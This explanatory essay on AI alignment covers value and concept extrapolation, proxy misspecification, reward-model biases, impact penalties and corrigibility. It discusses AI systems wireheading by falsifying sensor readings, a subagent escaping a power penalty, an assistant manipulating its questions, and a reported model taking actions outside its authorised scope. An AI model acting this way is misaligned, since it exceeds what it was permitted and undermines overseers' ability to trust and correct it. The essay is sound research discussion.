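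An AI can at least narrow down what to ask about. On AXRP, Armstrong described a classification task with images of one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to classify the training images, so there are hundreds of possible features. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, which makes those two features worth distinguishing. If the unlabelled images had mixed left and right halves instead, other features would have mattered. Likewise, an AI that can foresee a world with cheerful robots can tell that something can be cheerful without being human, but not whether the difference matters to anyone.

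### What it costs to leave a concept out

Designers also omit things that they can't measure or didn't think of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this is costly. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values, and give an AI a proxy, a stand-in goal that mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. Their assumptions are:

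- More of any attribute makes the person better off, and more of any mentioned attribute raises the proxy.
- More of any attribute uses up some of a limited resource.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The AI keeps improving the proxy as far as it can.

If the AI settles in some final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

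The main theorem assumes that, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, if an AI pursues a proxy that omits an attribute, then for any level of utility, however low, the person's utility eventually falls to that level or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, an AI can pursue some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

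Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure.

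Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20, the best possible. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is now 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1. Someone who tested the system early would have seen a real improvement.

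An extension of the same example compares two mistakes a designer could make when listing the concepts people value. The designer could omit well-being, or could include a fifth attribute that nobody values, such as the length of a blockchain, and give it the same weight as the rest. In the last two rows, well-being can fall below 0, and each point below 0 frees one of the 100 units.

| What the AI maximises | Result | True total |
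|---|---|---|
| All four attributes | 5 each | 20 |
| All four and one that nobody values | 4.5 each | 17.9 |
| Three, with well-being omitted and a minimum of 0 | 5.8 each, well-being 0 | 17.3 |
| Three, with a minimum of −100 | 8.2 each, well-being −100 | −75.5 |
| Three, with a minimum of −1,000 | 19.1 each, well-being −1,000 | −943 |

When no attribute can fall below 0, leaving out an attribute people value does about as much harm as including a useless one. The omission becomes far worse when the omitted attribute can become very bad, as health, freedom or well-being can. Including a useless attribute wastes the resources the AI spends on it, so the loss depends on its weight. In the example, the useless attribute would reduce the total to 3.9 if it had ten times the weight of the others. A designer who isn't sure whether people value a concept intrinsically therefore has a reason to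 include it with a small weight, although somebody will then have to extend that concept too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a short list could work if people keep revising it. They measure each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the amount of the resource that increase uses. At the start of the example, the sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop or choose a new proxy. The guarantee holds only if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and if people notice when an unlisted attribute starts to matter.

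### Values that refer to a person's own model of the world

In this model, once a designer has named an attribute, the AI knows what the name refers to. Wentworth questioned this assumption in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly value things like trees and other people's happiness, rather than raw sense data or arrangements of molecules. They infer these things from what they see and hear, so in statistical language the things are latent variables in people's world-models. People also want these things to be real. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily somewhere, even if they will never find out whether this is true.

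This creates a difficulty when the person's model is wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopted this person's world-model would make bad predictions, but one that kept its own, better model might find nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost, leaving part of the person's utility function without an input. A physician who stopped believing in the Greek element "air" could still aim for the patient's health, but it is less clear what deeper value, if any, a wish for happy ghosts serves. The wish might come from love for a dead grandmother, which an AI could respect in other ways, or it might be only about the ghosts.

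Asking people to rank possible worlds doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of two worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a remote country. Unless the AI already knows that the genocide matters, the pictures probably won't show it, and people will rank the worlds about equally. If some pictures show mass graves in a news broadcast and people rank those worlds low, the AI may conclude that they object to the broadcast. Ranking the AI's possible actions is also difficult, because people can't work out all the consequences and some actions may not fit into their world-model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

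Many concepts have counterparts in the world, and the natural latents described in the previous section are one attempt to identify them. For concepts without counterparts, the researcher Abram Demski argued in a comment on the essay against using a general rule for matching one model to another. People have long experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist, and he wanted the AI to learn which ways of dealing with such discoveries they would endorse. This fits Armstrong's approach well, since it treats the extension of a concept as dependent on people's preferences. But an AI would then need to know some of those preferences before it could work out what the others are about.

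### Why behaviour is not enough

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. But some values don't influence choices, such as concern for strangers whom one's actions never affect. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mathematically analyses a more general obstacle, which applies even when choices do bear on a value.

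One way to model a person is as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Because people make mistakes, the observer can't assume that the planner is perfect. But if any planner is allowed, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that turns it into π.

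Yudkowsky's brother who gives his sister penicillin is an example. Here are four explanations of everything he does:

| What he values | How he plans |
|---|---|
| His sister's life | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| His sister's death | He chooses what is bad by his own standards, with some exceptions |
| Nothing | He acts this way regardless of what he values |
| Performing exactly these actions | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

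Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity doesn't select the first explanation. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it. "He values nothing and acts this way" contains little else, so it is close to the shortest explanation possible. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns the first explanation into its opposite. The minus signs cancel, so the predicted behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

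The sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and argue for it informally. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's planning would have to include such details. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program.

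Filan's reversals would become visible at some future date, but a reversed reward with a reversed planner matches a person's behaviour at all times, so waiting will not expose it. The observer has to add *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonable planning. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about who is making a mistake.

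In an online discussion of an essay on alignment, one commenter argued that the difficulty is easy to overcome in practice, because children learn values from examples and developers could collect a large set of people's judgments and train a model to predict them. The essayist replied that such a model learns what people would say about their values, and people sometimes misreport what they want. A model that predicts people's statements well has learned many of their shared assumptions from the way they talk, but someone still has to decide how far to trust those statements.

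### Partial preferences

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong tried to supply the missing assumptions. He looked for preferences in people's thoughts, which the result about behaviour doesn't cover. When someone thinks "I wish I were rich", they compare two imagined situations that differ in one respect and prefer one of them. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference* and proposes to count it as evidence of what the person values. He acknowledges that this is a normative assumption, which no fact about the world requires us to make.

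Few people have many such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI would also need to know how they would answer simple questions. Asking a question can create a preference the person didn't have before. Armstrong therefore limits the questions to ones that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where the person's concepts may no longer apply.

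The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover new situations, and adds the groups together, weighted by strength. *Meta-preferences*, such as "I want to be more generous", change the weights. Suppose a man's wish to watch videos in the evening has a weight of 3 and his wish to see friends has a weight of 2. If he also wishes that videos appealed to him less, and this halves their weight to 1.5, his wish to see friends becomes the stronger one. A weaker meta-preference might not reduce the weight enough to change the order.

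The procedure is also meant to separate ends from means. Armstrong gives the example of someone who wants to date a particular person because they think the relationship would make them happy and respected. The AI would record "being happy" and "being respected" as the preferences, and would steer them away from the relationship if it knew that it would bring neither. Similarly, a shopper who wants "natural" products may care about health, tradition or pollution, and each of those is easier to extend to a world of synthetic food than "natural" is. But some people object to the technique of genetic modification itself, rather than to its results.

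One commenter doubted that extending preferences was possible. He valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this. He thought the problem belonged to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what the words in people's thoughts refer to. This is the pointers problem again, and the agenda suggests testing which facts about the world can be predicted from a person's thoughts. That should work for familiar cases, where everything that usually accompanies consciousness is present, but the commenter was asking about unfamiliar ones.

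Armstrong estimated a 10% chance, or a little more, that this approach could lead to safe AI, though he was 95% confident that some of the ideas would help other methods. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he later tried the procedure on an imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and came away thinking there might be a cleaner way to combine the preferences.

### Means that become ends

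A list of ends can go out of date without any change in physics or technology, because people can come to want a means for its own sake. Suppose the man who saved for security has retired with more than he can ever spend, but still checks his balance every morning and is pleased when it rises. He may now want a high balance for its own sake. Similarly, people may first want status because it brings them jobs and friends, and go on wanting it when they need neither.

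One can test whether money has become an end for the man by holding the consequences fixed. If it has, he would still prefer the larger of two balances after learning that he could never spend the difference. The test is hard to run cleanly because people tend to imagine uses for the money even when told there are none. The same words can also express several preferences at once. Armstrong wants to understand black holes, which is different from wanting somebody to understand them. Wanting the energy that people might extract from a black hole is a third preference, and the only one of the three that is for a means.

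If the balance has become an end, "balance" needs extending after all, and somebody must decide whether funds that shops refuse count towards it. The man may also wish he cared less about the number. Under the 2019 agenda, that wish would reduce the number's weight, perhaps to almost nothing. In either case, an AI that had classified money as only a means years earlier, and never checked again, would get his present wishes wrong. Treating every persistent habit as a new end would be equally wrong, since the man may be checking his balance only because he used to need to.

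People also differ in what they value as ends. One villager might care about a forest only because it keeps the water clean, while her neighbour cares about the forest itself. If engineers build a filter that cleans the water equally well, the villager no longer needs the forest, but somebody still has to decide whether a plantation of identical trees would count as a forest for her neighbour. An AI that serves both has to extend "forest" as long as either of them values it as an end. The list of value concepts could therefore become very long for a large population, and Armstrong's restriction would save less work than it does for one person.

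Combining the lists is also difficult. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's utility function by its intensity and adding the results. One objection he discusses is that many preferences are about other people's behaviour or experiences, such as a wish to promote a religion. If these count in full, the sum can favour changing a person's life to suit other people's wishes. Leaving them out would exclude something many believers value for its own sake.

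### What learned reward models track

Developers of language models already face a version of this problem. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. People presumably want answers that are correct and useful, but the reward model can rely on anything that tends to accompany such answers. Training can then turn a sign of quality into one of the language model's goals.

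*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models, and language models acting as judges, for five such features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. The models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. People may also like lists, so these numbers alone don't prove a mistake. The miscalibration rate, which measures how often the models' preferences differ from people's, is clearer evidence, and it was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness. Further training on counterfactual examples, which deliberately alter one of these features, reduced average miscalibration by 6.9%.

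Some of the trouble begins in the data, where surface features can predict the labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for such features and applies it to RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. In the benchmark's safety section, the odds of a response having one label rather than the other were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. Every response with such a refusal had the same label, a precision of 1.00. A reward model could therefore do well on these examples by recognising the apology, without any concept of harm. The test examined only the benchmark, so it doesn't show whether any particular model learned to do this.

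Removing one false sign can make another more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features at once, and that correcting for length alone redirects training towards the others, most likely agreement with the user and a confident tone. As with the rubes and bleggs, weight taken off one feature has to go to the others, and nothing ensures that it goes to correctness. Correcting for length can also penalise long answers that people want. According to work that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response, and also lowered overall accuracy. Length is partly a false sign and partly something people want, so neither removing it from the reward nor leaving it in captures their preferences well.

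Researchers can also look inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many features, to show how much each feature contributes to the score. One feature, labelled "guidance and support", has a positive weight of 0.00036. The texts that activate it include offers of further help, but also a friendly message that ends with "Take care!" The feature might respond to support or just to a warm tone, and the two occur together in most polite conversations. Reading the weights gives researchers a list of candidate concepts, but they would need texts that are supportive but cold, or warm but unhelpful, to decide between them.

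None of these methods is well suited to finding a feature that every example shares. *UNMASK* found no significant feature among 95 candidates in the part of RewardBench2 about following precise instructions, but this result does not establish whether there was nothing to find or the method could not express it. If every answer in a dataset respects some value that nobody thought to violate, the labels will contain no information about that value, just as the records of happy and sad people contained no information about their being human.

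## Whether impact, power and obedience count as value concepts

Designers of AI systems rely on concepts such as low impact, limited power and obedience, which, unlike happiness and security, hardly anyone wants for their own sake. Armstrong and Gorman used such examples when they distinguished their four terms. If these concepts need extending too, then extending only what people value intrinsically would leave out much of what is supposed to keep an AI safe.

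### A penalty for gaining power

Turner and colleagues designed *attainable utility preservation* to limit an AI's power and side effects without telling it what people value. The method relies on power being useful for almost any goal. If an agent suddenly becomes able to achieve many unrelated goals, it has probably gained power.

Designers choose a set of *auxiliary rewards*, which the agent does not pursue. For each auxiliary reward R, Q_R(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then did its best to earn R. The penalty for an action compares this with doing nothing:

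penalty(s, a) = Σ_R |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, no action)|.

The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a multiple of the penalty.

Suppose a hospital robot earns 10 points for delivering medicine by the usual route and 12 for delivering it faster with a master key. The auxiliary rewards are for being in the basement, holding a crate and keeping the lights off, none of which anyone in the hospital cares about.

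| Action | Q for basement | Q for crate | Q for lights off | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the usual route | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Take the master key | 9 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Drain its own battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

If the penalty has a weight of 1, the usual route is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the master key is worth 12 − 13 = −1, so the robot leaves the key alone. The formula also penalises draining the battery, because it counts losses of ability as well as gains. Turner suspected that the choice of auxiliary rewards hardly matters for advanced agents, since power helps with nearly all of them.

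In *Appendix*, an essay on how a subagent could get powerful, Armstrong describes a case where the formula doesn't match the ordinary idea of power. A subagent is a second agent that the original one builds. The formula adds up what the original agent could achieve, but not what the subagent could achieve. The subagent can therefore become very powerful without much changing what the original agent could achieve, so the penalty stays much the same.

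Armstrong and Gorman describe this as "power" and "side effects" splintering when we move from typical situations to general ones. They add that one could equally say the concepts stayed the same and only their correlation with the formula broke down. The second description seems better for "power". A general is powerful because of his army, even if he never leaves his tent, and most people would say a machine with an obedient subagent is powerful for the same reason.

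The everyday concept of power is less help when the subagent takes no orders from the agent that made it. The original agent has gained no power in the usual sense, but people are in just as much danger. The designers wanted no machine to be able to override people, and limiting one agent's power was a means to that.

Turner, commenting on Armstrong's essay, called this the main remaining open problem for impact measures. But he thought it plausible that someone could define an agent's own power cleanly, and he compared the failure to a bad design choice rather than a difficulty in specifying values. If he is right, "power" is more like "mass" than like "happiness", and designers could cover the new cases with a better definition, without consulting people's preferences, though they would still have to decide whose power to limit.

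Armstrong and Gorman present the repair of "power" as concept extrapolation and use the narrower term, value extrapolation, for their other example, in which an AI tampers with its reward. But the agent in the power example subtracts the penalty from its reward, so its goal depends on the concept of power that the penalty is supposed to express. Extending that concept could therefore count as value extrapolation by their definition, even though few people care intrinsically how powerful a hospital robot is.

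### Which concept breaks in wireheading

*Wireheading* means taking control of the signal that measures one's reward instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The AI that falsifies its carbon dioxide readings is an example. Armstrong and Gorman list three ways to describe what fails: the concept of measured carbon dioxide, the link between the concentration and the reward, or the link between the reward and the reward signal. People can still apply the concept of clean air as before, so the AI's goal needs extending rather than that concept.

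Armstrong's 2020 proposal includes an example with rubes and bleggs. The AI represents five properties of the objects themselves, such as colour and shape, and its detectors' reports of those five properties. In training the reports are always right, so a reward for real rubes agrees with a reward for reported rubes. When the AI's model expands to include situations where the reports are wrong, the two rewards can disagree, and the original reward splinters. The AI can treat this as a warning of possible wireheading and ask for more information, or follow a built-in rule against wireheading.

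Even after the ambiguity is detected, the wrong reading may fit the training data better. Suppose the detectors misclassify 10 of 1,000 training objects, and the reward depends on what they report. "Count the reported rubes" then matches the reward for all 1,000 objects, while "count the rubes" matches it for only 990. More data of the same kind would widen the gap. On AXRP, Armstrong accepted that wireheading always explains the training data best because it fits perfectly, so something other than fit has to count against it.

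Seizing a detector affects a small, simple part of the world, whereas the reward people intended depends on a much larger part. Armstrong hopes that a formula could capture this difference. He gave about 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading clearly enough for designers to set it aside, without looking much into human values.

It would be hard to use such a formula to distinguish ordinary maintenance from tampering. An engineer who wipes soot off a detector and someone who wraps it in a filter both change the readings by touching one small object. To tell these cases apart, the AI has to know what the readings are for. The size of the affected region is also little help when what people value is small, such as the condition of a single painting.

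If a formula did work, designers could apply the concept of wireheading in new situations without asking what people want there. But Armstrong pointed out that adding the formula would itself be a value judgment, like adding a rule against random reversals.

### Obedience and the well-intentioned assistant

An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, for example by changing its goal or switching it off. Armstrong told AXRP that corrigibility is an attempt to extend a familiar concept, the well-intentioned human assistant, to a superhuman AI.

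In Armstrong's view, most research approaches to corrigibility, including his own earlier methods, are attempts to replace an agent's goal with another without bad effects. An agent that expects to lose its present goal may have a reason to prevent the change. Armstrong's process for extending values is meant to avoid replacing the goal.

A good human assistant follows instructions, asks when unsure, tells the truth and leaves decisions to the employer. These features go together partly because the assistant has limited influence over the employer. A superhuman AI could follow every instruction and ask permission at every step, yet still make every decision itself by wording each question so that the answer was always yes.

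"Obedience" could therefore mean following instructions or leaving people in charge. Many people want to run their own lives even if someone else would do it better, which suggests that they value being in charge for its own sake. Hardly anyone feels that way about a machine following instructions word for word. A designer who extended only the concepts that people value for their own sake would have to extend "being in charge", but might leave "following instructions" with its old meaning in a system trained to follow instructions.

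### Planetary orbits and human extinction

In 2021 Armstrong, drawing on discussions with Gorman, argued that an AI needs human values to apply safety concepts at all. He disagreed with the view that researchers can first make a powerful AI do a limited task safely and add human values afterwards. Yudkowsky's example of such a task is to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate, without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect.

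A capable AI would affect the rest of the world, even if only by ordering supplies or causing tiny disturbances that grow over time. Its designers would want it to avoid large or dangerous impacts, but Armstrong argued that human values define which impacts are large and which are dangerous. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will be significantly different in a billion years. If it measured impact by the mass displaced, it would count killing every human as trivial by comparison, and might kill everyone to restore the orbits.

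Some choices would remain even after the AI had copied the strawberry without harming anyone. If it had built tiny robots to do the work, it would have to decide whether people could use them afterwards, and which people. Those decisions could change who holds power, and measuring how much matter the AI had displaced would not help it make them.

Armstrong had made a similar point about a robot beside a conveyor belt. People want the robot to rescue a vase that the belt is carrying towards a fall, but to leave sushi alone when the belt is carrying it to a diner. In both cases an object will soon be gone unless the robot acts. To behave well in both, the robot has to know that people want to eat the sushi and keep the vase.

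Armstrong listed chaotic changes in the weather among the large impacts that people are indifferent to. One commenter objected that people leave the weather to luck only because they can't control it. If an AI knew that running a fan for a few minutes would steer a hurricane towards a city, the commenter argued, it would have to take the city into account. Armstrong replied that people would still be mostly indifferent if the change preserved the important features, for example if the same weather arrived six days later. The exchange supports his main claim, since both of them used human values to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. It also suggests that the more an AI can predict and control, the more of its effects people will care about.

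Turner's penalty avoids part of the argument because it measures the agent's abilities rather than the mass it moves. Slightly different orbits in a billion years would hardly affect whether the hospital robot could reach the basement, but human extinction might affect this greatly, since nobody would be left to stop the robot. The comparison between orbits and extinction therefore doesn't refute every value-free measure of impact. The conveyor belt example is harder for Turner's method because moving a vase or a plate of sushi may barely change the robot's own abilities.

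In a separate debate, a researcher suggested that an impact measure can depend on values, as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them. The example was an algorithm that infers what people care about from how they have left the world. An unbroken vase in a busy room, for instance, suggests that people have been walking around it. This is a reasonable standard for a method, but it implies that "impact" partly summarises what people value. A designer extending the concept to a new situation would then have to extend some of those values too.

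### How much an assistant has to know

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the meanings of "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, but called this a very weak conclusion. Any superintelligent AI will contain some information about human values, and Shah thought the language model GPT-3 might already have more of it than he did. He saw no need to build all human values into the AI. It could instead do what a well-motivated person would do on someone else's behalf.

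The researcher Steven Byrnes compared two requests that a woman called Alice might make of an assistant. She could ask it to help as much as possible while avoiding anything she would regard as catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. Or she could ask it to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximise that function in every situation, however bizarre. Byrnes thought the first request was manageable, but the second was very hard and much more likely to end in catastrophe if the function contained a mistake.

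Byrnes also argued that an AI could watch many videos and form a concept of actions that people widely regard as uncontroversial. More complex norms would require more videos, but making the AI want to follow them would be no harder. He imagined checking each plan, for example by requiring that it match "I'm causing destruction" by less than 1% and "the supervisor wouldn't like this" by less than 1%. If no plan passed, the AI would do nothing.

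Another commenter warned that an AI searching for plans that pass a list of handwritten checks would find plans that violate some unstated requirement. The checks could be useful only if the AI generated its plans in some other way.

Armstrong answered Byrnes with a case in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two advanced AI designs is deployed, and that either design will lead to an unfamiliar world. Past norms might not determine which is acceptable. Shah replied that a good personal assistant would describe the options and their consequences and ask. If the answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI could ask how people wanted it to ask. As a last resort, it could choose at random or take an average. Byrnes would have the AI treat a plan that leads to an unfamiliar world as unacceptable until a supervisor approves it. He would not use such an AI for jobs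 where inaction is dangerous, such as running the electric grid.

In a follow-up, Armstrong argued that the AI needs a good grasp of human values even to know when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. An AI that asked about everything would be useless, but if it asked only about large movements, it wouldn't ask about this one.

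He also worried that an AI could reach an ordinary-looking result by an extraordinary method, such as making a persuasive video whose colours happen to hypnotise one particular viewer. Byrnes replied that he wanted the AI to check the whole plan as the AI itself understood it, not as it would look to a person watching. This check could catch the hypnosis if the AI's concept of acceptable persuasion covered a method no human had ever used.

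Wei Dai, who has written widely on philosophical problems in AI safety, pressed Shah on a related case. A person's AI receives a message from that person's friend containing a new moral argument, but a hostile AI may have manipulated the friend. Shah would have the person's AI explain its concern and let the person decide whether to read the message. Dai answered that cautious people would be cut off from philosophical discussion and incautious ones would be manipulated, unless the AI could tell good arguments from ones designed only to persuade. Shah hoped the AI could do this, or at least present persuasive counterarguments.

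Shah and Byrnes make a good case in their replies against building in a complete list of values. Armstrong and Gorman came to agree that an AI needs only enough assumptions to work out further values when it needs them. But deference and norm-following depend on other concepts, such as "informed", "uncontroversial" and "in doubt", which may break down in the same unfamiliar situations. Byrnes may be right that pointing an AI at prevailing norms takes a fixed amount of effort, but extending those norms to a case that appears in no video takes more work. Doing nothing is a sensible default when people have time to decide, but it doesn't help when inaction also selects one of the two designs.

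### Whether "authorised" is a value concept

OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in these tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The report does not establish whether the model misunderstood its limits or disregarded them.

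Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute are more informative on this question. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway because it was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests, the instructions had said that anything not listed was out of scope. A better concept of scope would probably not have been enough in those cases, because the model had already been told what was out of scope. The tests were simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the institute noted that awareness of being in a simulation could have affected the model's behaviour.

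An obedient model can still misapply the concept "authorised". Much of the concept is factual, since a person either gave permission or did not. A designer can also make it stricter by ruling that anything unlisted is forbidden, which settles many new cases without reference to anyone's values. But the list uses concepts that can splinter. Suppose someone allows an AI to edit the files in one folder, and the folder contains a shortcut to a file shared by the whole company. The permission might or might not cover the shared file, and the AI should try to follow the reading its user intended.

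An AI that stopped at every unlisted action would rarely exceed its authority, but it would often leave work undone. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra had become less prone to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI found it difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. The balance people want depends on what is at stake, so "authorised" is partly a matter of record and partly a value concept.

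### A reading that covers safety concepts

Armstrong would extend only the concepts closely related to human values. If "closely related" covers only what people value for its own sake, then "authorised", "impact" and the power of a hospital robot are mostly excluded. An AI could then extend "happiness" correctly and still misapply the rules meant to restrain it.

The restriction is safer if it also covers any concept in a system's goal, constraints or permissions for which the choice of extension would change the system's actions in ways that matter to people. For example, suppose the designers of the AI that manages a man's savings tell it to keep him secure, make only authorised payments, avoid large losses and report honestly.

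| Concept | A new case | Valued for its own sake | Covered by the wider reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Money that its issuer can cancel | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised payment | A contract that later makes payments by itself | No | Yes |
| Large loss | A cheap coin that was a gift from his grandfather | No | Yes |
| Honest report | A true summary worded so that he will agree | Perhaps | Yes |
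| Balance | Funds that shops refuse | No | No |
| Blockchain | One more block | No | No |

The wider reading raises the number of concepts from one or two to four. It still excludes "balance" and "blockchain", as long as no goal or rule depends on them. The added concepts come from the rules that designers choose to write, so the list does not grow every time the AI learns something new about banks or physics.

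Counting concepts understates the extra work, though. "Large loss" is one concept, but applying it to the coin requires knowing what the man cares about besides money, which in principle could include anything he values. A concept such as "power" or "wireheading" would add much less work if Turner or Armstrong found the definition he hopes for, since a formula could then settle most new cases.

The extensions also do not have to match human ones everywhere. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not use especially human-like concepts, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI actually gets a chance to go rogue. On that view, the savings AI's concept of honesty could be odd in situations that never arise. The essay concedes that an AI with its own long-term goals might still look for the nearest harmful plan that its other motives allow.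 Such an AI would be searching for cases where its concept of honesty differs from the man's, so designers could not rely on those cases being rare.

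## How candidate extensions are generated and chosen

A designer who knows that an AI's goal depends on "happiness" still has to extend that concept from the training examples to new situations. First, the AI produces several candidate extensions that all fit the labelled examples but differ on new cases. Then the AI or its designers choose one candidate or combine several into a single goal.

The example of the AI that learned from videos of happy people shows why both stages matter. If its only candidate were "make videos of happy people", it might fill the universe with such videos. If it also had the candidate "make people happy", it could ask people which one they meant, or pursue a mixture of the two.

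Armstrong conjectures that an AI with a good world-model would easily find "make people happy". On AXRP he said that if this holds in a strong form, designers could point vaguely at some good outcomes and leave the rest to the AI. He doesn't expect extrapolation to work that well, and the less well it works, the more training data designers must supply. Most experiments have used much simpler concepts than happiness.

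### Why ordinary training gives one candidate

Standard training keeps one function that fits the labels, usually one that relies on the most obvious feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones doctors need it to find.

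Training several networks separately doesn't solve this, because each one tends to learn the same simple feature. Armstrong told AXRP that most machine learning produces a single candidate and that ensembles of networks produce a few more. Bayesian methods produce a huge number, but they start with a probability for each candidate, which he called "a bit of a cheat" in this case.

Aligned AI released a small benchmark for the problem in 2022. According to *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, each image shows a smiling or non-smiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the face. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word. The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one based on the face and one based on the word.

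Armstrong said on AXRP that the images are a toy model of wireheading. Suppose an AI gets a reward for images that count as "happy", and then learns to change the text in them. It can now write "HAPPY" on a frowning face, so it matters whether the reward was for the face or the word.

### Making two classifiers disagree

The unlabelled images show that the face and the word don't always match, but not which classifier is right. Lee and colleagues use these mismatches in a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which is a candidate.

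Every head has to classify the labelled images correctly, which a standard loss, L_xent, measures. On the unlabelled images, the method penalises *mutual information*, which is how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

L_MI(f₁, f₂) = D_KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) ).

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' answers, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. The loss is zero when the answers are statistically independent.

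Suppose there are 100 unlabelled images, 25 of each combination. If both heads classify by the word, each head's output determines the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one head classifies by the word and the other by the face, their outputs are independent, and the mutual information is 0.

Lee and colleagues point out that if the heads were rewarded for disagreeing, one head could copy the other on the labelled images and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled one, without using any new feature. This is much like Filan's reversals, in which a value flips as soon as the AI leaves familiar situations. DivDis instead penalises mutual information between the heads. Two heads that always give opposite answers have a mutual information of 1 bit, so they are penalised as heavily as two identical heads.

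A head could also bring the mutual information down to zero by answering "happy" to every unlabelled image. An optional term, L_reg, therefore penalises a head when its overall share of "happy" answers is far from the share the designers expect. The total loss is

Σ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ),

where the designers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. To choose between the trained heads, the method finds the unlabelled images on which their answers differ most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. With the happy faces, one label for a smiling face marked "SAD" could be enough.

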